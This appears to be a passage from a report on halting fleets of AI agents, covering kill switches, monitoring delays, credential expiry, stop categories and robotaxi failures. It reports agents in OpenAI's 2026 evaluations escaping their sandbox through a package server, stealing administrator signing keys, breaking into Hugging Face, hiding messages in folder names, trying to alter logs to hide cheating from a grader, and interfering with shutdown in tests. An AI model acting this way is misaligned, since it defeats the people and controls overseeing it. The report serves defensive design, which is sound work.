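OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring has surfaced the activity, so a pause could meet both 30-minute targets and still come an hour after the activity surfaced. At $20,000 of harm a minute, that hour would cost $1.2 million. The pause deadline doesn't make the response fast, but it is useful because it limits how long people can investigate while the agents keep working.

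In August, the rule still depended on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI was building software to end an evaluation if nobody answered a page within a short time. It described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its long-term goal. Less severe alarms would trigger milder responses.

The rule also covers only work that the system monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that no monitoring was running on the model behind the July break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever its stronger Astra models use tools.

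OpenAI moved closer to automatic stopping in September, when it announced monitoring for customers who use Astra. Software now checks the model's reasoning and actions and, without waiting for a person, stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the software will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. A user of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if a customer's own software is calling the model.

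OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these customers, describes further limits. The software reviews actions while the agent continues to work, so a harmful action may be complete before the agent is stopped. The software can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer's requests let it recognise later parts of the same conversation. For other requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the agent. One older way of calling the models has no such monitoring. Each stop affects a single conversation rather than a whole fleet of agents, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

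Both the automatic and the human parts of OpenAI's system performed badly on 20 September. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and found a gap in the network filter that let it send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Stan reports that the run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand. They did so two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most severe alarms.

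The alert may not have had the highest priority. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same route, and its monitoring had not given all of them the severity rating OpenAI expected. In some cases, an agent had sent requests to an outside service but failed to get the information it was seeking, and OpenAI's process treated this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. The company has since revised its procedures for intervening.

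After the danger from the single run had passed, OpenAI's managers also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second such pause in two months and that it came after the security improvements made since July had proved insufficient.

The software that OpenAI was building in August would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page. It might not have helped on 20 September, because someone answered within three minutes. A timer that stops when a person acknowledges an alert protects against an absent person but not against a slow decision. To cover slow decisions too, the timer has to keep running until someone either stops the agents or records why the alarm is false.

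### Automatic tightening and human loosening

In some systems, such as the payments fleet at its stricter levels, software tightens the restrictions and only a person can loosen them. A slow human response does less harm in these systems because the agents are already restricted during the investigation.

The payments example shows how much this can save. Suppose an alarm automatically moves the fleet to read-only, and this prevents 90% of the harm. A person takes 30 minutes to decide whether to stop everything. Because the agents continue some of their work, a false trip costs only $5,000. With 21 false trips and two real emergencies a year, the costs are:

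| Trigger | Harm in real emergencies | Cost of false trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders a full stop after 30 minutes | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Software orders a full stop after 10 seconds | $7,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,057,000 |
| Software blocks payments after 10 seconds, then a person decides on a full stop | $126,000 | $105,000 | $231,000 |

Most of the saving depends on the 90% figure. If the danger is a data leak, blocking payments prevents almost none of the harm, and the third row becomes slightly more expensive than the first.

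Requiring a person to release a stop adds to its cost when nobody is available. A full stop that costs $50,000 if someone releases it within an hour might cost $400,000 if it trips at night and nobody releases it for eight hours. At that price, the fully automatic brake would be cheaper than the human one only if it had two or fewer false trips a year. A company that lets software stop its fleet at night therefore also needs someone awake who can restart it.

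### Stopping unless someone objects

A timed default gives people a fixed period to cancel a stop before it happens. Toyota has long used this method on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. If the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of its section, the line stops. A worker can therefore pull the cord over a small doubt without stopping the line each time.

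A longer timer gives staff more time to disprove false alarms but lets real emergencies run longer. With a five-minute timer, the payments company's two real emergencies cost up to $200,000 a year. If staff can disprove 16 of the 21 false alarms in that time, the other five cause halts that cost $250,000, bringing the total to up to $450,000. With a 30-minute timer, staff might disprove every false alarm, but the emergencies would cost $1.2 million, the same as with no timer and a person who always takes half an hour. A 30-minute timer would still help in the worst cases by cutting a delay like the one on 20 September from 150 minutes to 30.

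The timer works only if cancelling requires evidence. If one click is enough, a tired responder will soon cancel alarms without reading them, and the default loses its effect. The cancel command also needs credentials that agents can't access, since an agent that could cancel its own alarms could keep working indefinitely.

### One person to stop, several to restart

Companies can also set different requirements for stopping and restarting. Suppose five people are on duty and each has a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency in time and ordering a stop. If any one of them can stop the fleet, the chance that someone does is 99%. The chance of a stop falls to 91% if two must agree and to 68% if three must.

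Letting any one person stop the fleet also produces more needless stops. If each of the five would wrongly order a stop after 1% of harmless alarms, the fleet stops after about 5% of them. If two people must order the stop, that falls to about 0.1%. The extra stops are probably worth accepting for the payments fleet, but requiring a second person may be safer for the ambulance agents, where a needless stop can kill someone.

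Restarting is different because a further delay usually does less harm than a second emergency. Suppose each manager approves one unsafe restart in five. If two managers must agree and they judge independently, they approve only one in 25. But if both rely on the same faulty test report, they will probably make the same mistake, and the second approval adds almost no protection. At least one of them should therefore examine evidence the other hasn't used, such as the bank's own record of recent payments.

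## How a stop reaches every running copy

A stop order has to take effect in all 200 copies of the payments agent, in any other agents they have started, and in any copy that the company has lost track of. The company can enforce the order in the agent's own program, at the tool gateway, through credentials, on the network, at the model server or in the hardware. Each enforcement point halts different things. Those further from the agent usually stop more copies, but they also tend to stop more unrelated work.

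### Stopping the agent's own program

The nearest enforcement point is the loop in which the harness passes the model's requests to tools. The harness can read a halt setting between steps and end the loop if the setting is on. This is the least disruptive kind of stop, because the harness can save the agent's work first and other programs keep running. But because the harness reads the setting only between steps, if an agent has just started a twenty-minute database job, the loop may not end until the job does.

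The operating system can end the harness at once, but a script that the agent started in the background may keep running because it doesn't depend on the loop or the model. To stop such scripts too, a company can run each agent in a container or a virtual machine, a walled-off environment that staff can delete along with everything inside it. Deleting it also destroys unsaved work and evidence that investigators may need.

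Ending one copy doesn't prevent another from starting. Companies often use supervisor software that restarts crashed programs, and it may treat a halted agent as a crashed one. A stop therefore has to block new launches as well as end running copies. It also has to reach unlisted copies, such as one an employee started for a test and forgot.

### The tool gateway and the credentials

A tool gateway is a server that all of a fleet's tool calls pass through. The company can block every call by changing one setting there. It doesn't need a list of running copies, because even a forgotten copy has to use the gateway.

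A stop at the gateway doesn't block actions that take another route. For example, a payments agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to contact the bank directly. The model also keeps running, so the agents keep proposing payments and the company keeps paying for the model's output. Unless the gateway can distinguish people from agents, the stop also blocks staff from paying urgent invoices through it.

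Withdrawing credentials can close some of these other routes. Most services require a password, key or token, and an agent without one can't use them from any machine. However, the withdrawal may not take effect immediately. Many services accept signed tokens, digital passes that state who holds them and when they expire. A service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting a cancelled token until the token expires. The company could replace the key that signs the tokens, but that would also lock out people and programs outside the fleet.

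The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows other limits of this method. Many research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, the internal package server, so OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn it from one agent without affecting the rest. Agents later obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. They also stole the key used to sign administrator tokens, which let them create new administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found this key in files left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Some agents also used credentials that Hugging Face's customers had exposed on the internet, which OpenAI could not cancel.

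### The network

A firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic stops every program behind it from reaching systems outside it, including any the company doesn't know about. An agent can still delete files on its own side of the firewall.

Any exception to the block is a possible way out. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they used the package server, which could reach the internet, as a relay. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest workloads, one around each agent's environment and one around the group of machines that hosts it. It is also adding controls to prevent agents from changing their own network limits.

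Cutting the network can interfere with the stop if logs, heartbeats and halt orders use the same connections as the agents. Staff can then no longer tell which copies are still running, and some copies may never receive the order. A separate network for management traffic avoids this problem, as long as the agents can't reach it.

### The model server and the hardware

The model server runs the model and answers requests from every copy. If it refuses the fleet's requests, no agent can choose its next step. Each copy can still carry out the tool call it has just received, so the payments fleet could take up to 200 more actions if each reply contains one call. Background scripts also keep running. The stop fails if the harness switches to another provider's model when the usual one is unavailable.

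The side effects depend on who stops the model. The payments company can cancel the access key its fleet uses, and its customer-service chatbot will keep working if it has its own key. If the provider takes the model offline, every customer loses it, and as IT Brew points out, some may run critical services on it.

Cutting a machine's power stops everything running on it, but also erases its memory and may leave a payment half-recorded. In a cloud data centre, scheduling software moves a failed machine's work to a healthy one, so the agents may soon be running again. More selective hardware controls are new. Nvidia launched one, Sentry, on 28 September 2026. According to IT Brew, it is meant to monitor agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries.

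### A switch that agents cannot reach

A stop must work whether or not the agent cooperates, so the simplest kill switch, a message telling every agent to stop, is not enough. A model may misread the message or follow hidden instructions that contradict it, and some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

The switch also has to run on a different system from the one it stops. An agent that gains administrator access to a machine can change any program on it, which may include the kill switch. In the hour before OpenAI's staff began to stop the test runs on 19 July, an agent took over part of the software that ran its own test, so a stop that relied on that software might have failed.

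Logs need the same separation. The models involved in the incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. It now advises companies to assume that models may attack the controls, and to use several controls that don't depend on one another.

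The payments company could set up such a control by arranging for its bank to block all outgoing payments when an authorised manager calls. Even an agent that had taken over the company's whole network couldn't lift the block, as long as the bank refused requests to lift it from any account on that network. The block would also stop payroll, so it makes more sense as a backup than as the first response.

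### The four parts of stop time

Stop time runs from the start of a dangerous condition to the last harmful action. When permissions last for a fixed period, it has four parts:

stop time = detection + decision + propagation + expiry

Detection is the time until a monitor or a person notices the danger, and decision is the time from then until someone orders the stop. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach an enforcement point. Expiry is how long permissions already granted remain valid after that.

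Suppose the payments company's monitor takes ten minutes to detect a fault and a manager takes half an hour to order a stop. The order reaches the server that issues credentials within ten seconds, and the server stops issuing new ones. Existing credentials remain valid for up to five minutes. The fleet takes 1,200 actions a minute throughout.

| Part | Longest time | Actions the fleet can take |
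|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 12,000 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 36,000 |
| Propagation | 10 seconds | 200 |
| Expiry | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| Total | 45 minutes 10 seconds | 54,200 |

The 6,000 actions after the server stops issuing credentials are a worst case, in which every copy has just renewed. If the copies renew at different times, their credentials have two and a half minutes left on average, and the copies can take about 3,000 actions.

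The company could instead have the gateway check the operating state every ten seconds and refuse all calls once the state is "halted". The fleet could then take at most 200 actions after the order, and the company would not have to wait for an expiry. If every action were a payment at the $5,000 limit, those 200 payments would total $1 million, compared with $30 million for 6,000 payments.

The faster check matters most when the decision to stop is also fast. If a manager takes half an hour to decide, removing the expiry period cuts the total number of actions by only 11%. If software orders the stop within ten seconds, removing it cuts the total by about a third, from 18,400 actions with five-minute credentials to 12,400.

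Short-lived credentials still have an advantage, because they stop a copy that the order never reaches. If a machine loses its connection to the company, its credentials expire within five minutes. Engineers call this kind of permission a lease. The holder has to keep renewing it, and the company stops the holder by refusing to renew.

Very short leases are fragile, however. With ten-second credentials, the 200 copies would need about 20 renewals a second, and a two-minute fault in the credential server would halt the whole fleet. If the credentials lasted five minutes and each copy renewed at the halfway point, they could all keep working through the same fault.

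Real fleets may have several routes to the same harmful action, with more than one enforcement point on each. An action has to pass every point on its route, so the route closes as soon as any one of them does. The fleet has stopped only when its slowest route has closed:

time to close one route = the shortest time among its enforcement points

time to stop the fleet = the longest time among its routes

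Suppose the usual route to the bank passes through the gateway and also needs a credential that expires after five minutes. A stop order closes this route in ten seconds, because the gateway acts before the credential expires. But if one copy has obtained a bank password that works without the gateway and stays valid for a day, the fleet's last harmful payment could come a day after the order. Making the gateway faster wouldn't help, because the company would have to find and close the second route.

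### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI had to close many such routes in July while running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents had been using the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's incident report gives many of the times to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time.

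An internal team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff handled the 27 June alert, but neither group stopped the agents. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package server the day before the alert, and they kept using it for another week. An alarm gets agents stopped sooner only if it reaches someone who understands why the alarm matters and can order a stop.

The first interruption, the outage of 4 July, was an accident. The next day responders found signs of an administrator-level intrusion and took the server offline. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

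By 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had reached the internet again. By that afternoon they were also communicating again, this time through messages in folder names. The rebuild had closed the routes responders knew about, but the agents could still reach the server and had the same kinds of task. Many of those tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The research model behind most of the activity had also trained while the first message board was in use, so wiping the server didn't remove what the model had learned.

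Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after they had regained internet access. The alert was about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and nobody there had yet connected it with the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public three days earlier.

Responders began to stop the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's account suggests that responders spent much of the delay investigating the alert and tracing it to the evaluation. The payments fleet could take about 400,000 actions in the same time.

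Responders also had to remove accounts and programs that the agents had created, because these could outlast the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of containers that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. At 00:55, more than seven hours after they began to stop the runs, they deleted the administrator account from 19 July. Until then, anyone with its credentials might have been able to use it. Later that day, they blocked all new launches of the evaluation, cut off outgoing network access and removed the agents' access to the package server.

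According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that every workload using this family of research models was shut down. The company also locked away the models' weights, the learned numbers a model needs to run. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the activity, and of models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop after the shutdown reported two days earlier. On 29 July, ten days after the first runs ended, it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

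OpenAI reports no harm from that checkpoint, so not all of the ten days should count as stop time. But they show how hard it can be to confirm that a stop is complete. A busy copy is easy to find from its traffic, but a company may find a quiet one only if it keeps a full list of its models and where they run. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, which suggests it had no single command for this in July.

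The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained its own July incident in about an hour, not counting the time before discovery. Its task was smaller because the incident came from a single evaluation, which it had run 122 times. Investigators found that agents in 10 of those runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

### The UK's advice on halting agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the advice that organisations should be able to halt agents' activity immediately. The advice includes cutting agents off from the network and the model, so a company that followed it could stop even agents that no longer respond to their own software.

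Other parts of the advice would make such a stop easier. The NCSC recommends keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model server separate where possible, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. Each agent should have its own identity, so that a company can withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. Credentials should be short-lived where possible and limited to the task. Infosecurity Magazine adds that companies should include every key and logged-in session when assessing the damage an agent could do, and that a named person should be responsible for each operation.

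The NCSC also says that anyone running an agent that contacts outside systems should make it as easy as possible to identify where the agent's activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The victim of a runaway agent can then contact the one organisation able to stop it.

Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". A payments fleet that relied only on five-minute credentials wouldn't meet that standard.

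A fast stop can't undo harm that happened before anyone noticed. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made this point earlier in August when he said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), technology adviser Carl Heaton says the best step in the NCSC's advice is the first, in which a company decides how much autonomy an agent needs before it chooses any technical control. An agent that can only suggest payments does much less damage than one that can make them while the company decides whether to stop it. The NCSC plans to replace this provisional advice with formal guidance.

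### What commercial kill switches do

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, has added a kill switch to Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike claims that security staff can stop an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to their company's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

An administrator has to trigger the switch. TechRadar reports that it will stop agents first at a gateway and "soon" on the endpoint, the laptop or server where the agent runs. That order is surprising because CrowdStrike (2026) promoted the endpoint as the control point for agent security when it introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* listed the gateway among the parts not yet available at that launch. The block on restarting covers only the machine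 or group of machines that the administrator selects, so it may miss a copy running elsewhere.

MuleSoft's switch works at model proxies, which are gateways between agents and the models they use. MuleSoft claims in its marketing that the switch blocks a quarantined agent at every proxy simultaneously, and that neighbouring agents will also refuse its requests. However, the company's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a block that applies only at proxies where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy, one proxy at a time. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and customers must register each agent they want to monitor.

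The documentation also shows how much depends on setup. The switch blocks an agent only if the identifier in its token matches the blocked identifier character for character, so an agent that obtained another agent's token would presumably get through. The detector does nothing until the customer chooses at least one kind of behaviour to look for. No quarantine begins until a person has reviewed the case, and if a reviewer misses the first alert, an hour could pass before the next one, because by default the detector waits that long before repeating the same alert about the same agent. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restarting a test agent before an emergency.

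Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that these products solve the easier half of the problem. The hard part, he told Cybernews, is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what the agent did. The July incident largely supports him, since OpenAI took eleven and a half days to raise the decisive alert but only hours to begin stopping the runs. Stopping isn't always easy either, because the first stops were incomplete and finding the last checkpoint took another ten days.

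His objection applies less to a system-wide brake, because nobody has to identify the faulty agent before using it. The payments company can halt all 200 copies when it knows only that some of them are paying the wrong accounts, though this also interrupts the copies that are working properly. A company that can stop only one agent at a time has to investigate further before it acts, and the harm continues in the meantime.

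### Agents that other people run

A company's kill switch can stop only agents that depend on something the company controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July ran on OpenAI's machines, used OpenAI's models and took their tasks from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and block the agents from its own servers, but it couldn't stop them from running.

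Hugging Face also didn't know whom to ask. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. The connection emerged on 20 July, when the companies compared evidence and Hugging Face reported finding the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. If the agents' traffic had clearly identified its source, as the NCSC now recommends, Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI several days earlier.

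Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He recommends that companies control their own agents and use ordinary security measures to keep out everyone else's. For instance, the payments company could block a supplier's misbehaving agent from its purchasing system, but the agent could still contact the supplier's other customers.

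Openly released models are harder to stop. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download a copy and run it without the developer's servers or credentials. The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will keep working. If the developer built a shutdown feature into the accompanying software, the person running the model could remove it. A cloud provider could switch off its rented machines if it knew what they were running, but it can't switch off a computer in someone's office.

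## What a stop leaves unfinished and how work restarts

Stopping every copy of an agent doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted, and a scheduler will still send the emails the agent queued for the evening. If the agent was moving supplier records between two databases, some records may now be in both and others in neither. When Knight Capital's orders finally stopped, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could sell them.

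A halt also affects everyone who relies on the agents. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security advises organisations to list the important processes that depend on AI models and prepare a fallback for them. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, suggests looking for alternative models. But a replacement agent would make the same false payments if it used the same compromised lookup tool.

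### One interrupted batch of payments

Suppose one copy of the payments agent is working through 50 invoices of $2,000 each when the company halts the fleet. For each invoice, the agent sends an instruction to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger. It has completed both steps for 30 invoices. It was between the two steps on the 31st when the halt came, so the bank has the instruction but the ledger shows the invoice as unpaid. The agent hasn't started on the other 19.

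The compromised lookup tool supplied an attacker's account number for four of the 31 payments and would supply it for two of the remaining 19. The bank has not yet released the last eight payments, one of which is going to the attacker. Nobody at the company knows which account numbers are false.

The company can abandon the batch as it stands. The bank then releases the eight payments, and the attacker gets $8,000 in all. An agent that picks up the batch after the restart will see the 31st invoice as unpaid and pay it again. If the halt stopped all 200 copies at the same point, the duplicate payments could come to $400,000. A bank can refuse duplicates if each payment instruction carries a unique reference number and the agent reuses that number when it retries.

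If the company finishes the batch instead, 17 honest suppliers get their money on time, but the attacker gets another $4,000. Finishing makes sense when the reason for the halt is unrelated to the remaining actions, for example when the fleet has reached its limit on model costs.

Reversing the batch also goes badly. The bank can cancel the eight payments it still holds, which keeps $2,000 from the attacker but also cancels seven correct payments. The company can only ask the recipients to return the other 23. Twenty of those went to honest suppliers, who have no reason to return what the company owed them, and the attacker has probably emptied the account that received the other three.

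The company does better to decide payment by payment. It asks the bank to hold the eight, which only delays them, and compares the bank's record with its own ledger, which reveals the 31st payment. Staff phone the suppliers to confirm their account numbers. They then cancel the one false payment among the eight, release the other seven, and ask the receiving bank to freeze the three that got through. Finally, they use the confirmed numbers to pay the 19 remaining suppliers and the four whose payments were misdirected. The attacker gets at most $6,000.

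### Undoing actions one by one

Database engineers worked on a similar problem long before AI agents existed. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a supplier's record and then paid the supplier, the company needs to recall the payment before it deletes the record.

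A compensating action offsets a step without erasing it. After a refund, the supplier has still gone a week without the money, and a correction can't make people forget an email they have read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. In the payments fleet, an agent can withdraw a draft, may be able to recall a payment, and can't take back a leaked customer list.

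The same paper warns that compensation is hard when several agents' actions interleave. Suppose one agent records a $500 credit note from a supplier, and another deducts the $500 from that supplier's next payment. If the company later deletes the credit note as a mistake, the supplier is still $500 short until the company also corrects the payment.

Some research systems use a language model to plan the reversal. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out a weakness in SagaLLM, which relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. If the model outputs a made-up payment reference, the system could recall the wrong payment.

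Restoring the agent itself is easier. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the text an agent is working from and its computing environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. This may undo almost everything a programming agent has done in a sealed container, but for a payments agent it would restore the agent's notes without reversing any payments already made.

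*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. Most of the systems surveyed provide no definite list of decisions to repair after an agent has acted on a false record. The payments company would need a list of every payment that used the lookup tool after the attacker took it over. Without one, staff would have to check about 18,000 payments after three hours of normal operation.

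### Safe states and stop categories

The safe state of a stopped system, the condition in which it does the least harm, depends on what the system was doing. A lathe is safest when its spindle is still. An airliner in flight has to keep flying until the crew can land it, and a hospital ventilator with a minor fault should sound an alarm and keep delivering air. A trading program can safely cancel its unfilled orders, but also selling everything it holds may cause the loss the stop was supposed to prevent. The payments fleet is in a safe state when no new payments leave and the ledger includes every payment already sent.

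IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that machine builders use to describe how a machine reaches a safe state. The European version, EN 60204-1, has the same categories. The machine descriptions below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the agent equivalents are illustrations.

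| Category | Machine | Payments agents | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | Block every tool call and end every agent's program at once | Leaves steps half finished |
| 1 | Stop under control with the power on, then cut it | Refuse new payments, allow one minute to record those already sent, then withdraw all access | A dangerous agent keeps some access for a minute |
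| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Tell agents to wait, but leave them running with their credentials | A paused agent can still act |

Cutting the power isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine, because a heavy wheel may keep spinning for some time, while a motor that still has power can brake it. Similarly, a Category 0 stop halts agents' actions fastest, but staff may then need hours to find out which payments went through.

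In the minute that category 1 allows, the 200 copies could take up to 1,200 actions. If the gateway accepts only ledger entries during that minute, none of those actions can be a payment through it. The timer has to run outside the agents so a copy can't extend its own minute. Category 1 is probably the better choice for a rise in payment errors, and category 0 for stolen administrator credentials.

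According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, machine operators may use a category 2 stop only to change the operating mode, not in the event of danger. The same restriction makes sense for agents. A company could tell its agents to wait while it updates the ledger software, but an agent that has ignored other limits may also ignore an instruction to wait. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* adds that a risk evaluation must determine each machine's stop category, and that a category 0 stop takes priority.

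### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel ran over her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

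The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began moving towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car stopped again only because one of its wheels slipped against the woman's legs and the software registered a fault in its motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

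The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling out of traffic or staying put, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It mistook this collision for a side impact and pulled over. Cruise later said a mapping error had contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

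Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. He also notes that the industry's name for the state it was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition", means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one with the lowest possible risk. The car chose its safe state based on a faulty picture of the collision, which made the choice dangerous. A payments agent that reversed payments on its own after a halt could make a similar mistake if it relied on the records that had caused the halt.

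### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Staying put can also do harm, especially when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

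Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 p.m. it received far more requests than usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo says ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of these stops. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

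At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. The suspension stopped new rides but couldn't clear the streets at once. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing for several city departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. was blocked by a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

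SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. Waymo's account and the city's also differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four in which crews moved driverless cars.

Waiting for a person was a reasonable safe state for one car at a dark junction, but all the cars depended on the same remote staff, so a single power cut made many of them wait at once. Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests for help, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said regulators should make sure companies have backup remote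 operations for a catastrophic failure.

### Stranded fleets in 2026

A larger stoppage followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of busy roads. A traffic officer said at least 100 taxis had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

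The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. Each car followed its minimum-risk strategy and stopped where it was. Several vehicles hit stopped cars from behind, and some passengers waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. A draft Chinese safety standard now requires a driverless car that loses its connection or remote help to handle the situation with its own systems.

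Even a safe state may not last. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Similarly, a paused agent's login may expire before the agent has recorded its last payment, or the agent may hold a lock on a file that other programs need. A company therefore has to know how long each safe state can last and what staff must do before it ends.

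### Releasing the latch

Releasing a latched brake and starting the agents should be separate steps. Resetting a machine's emergency stop normally only permits a restart, and the operator then gives a start command. Kollmorgen states the underlying rule that a reset must not create a hazard.

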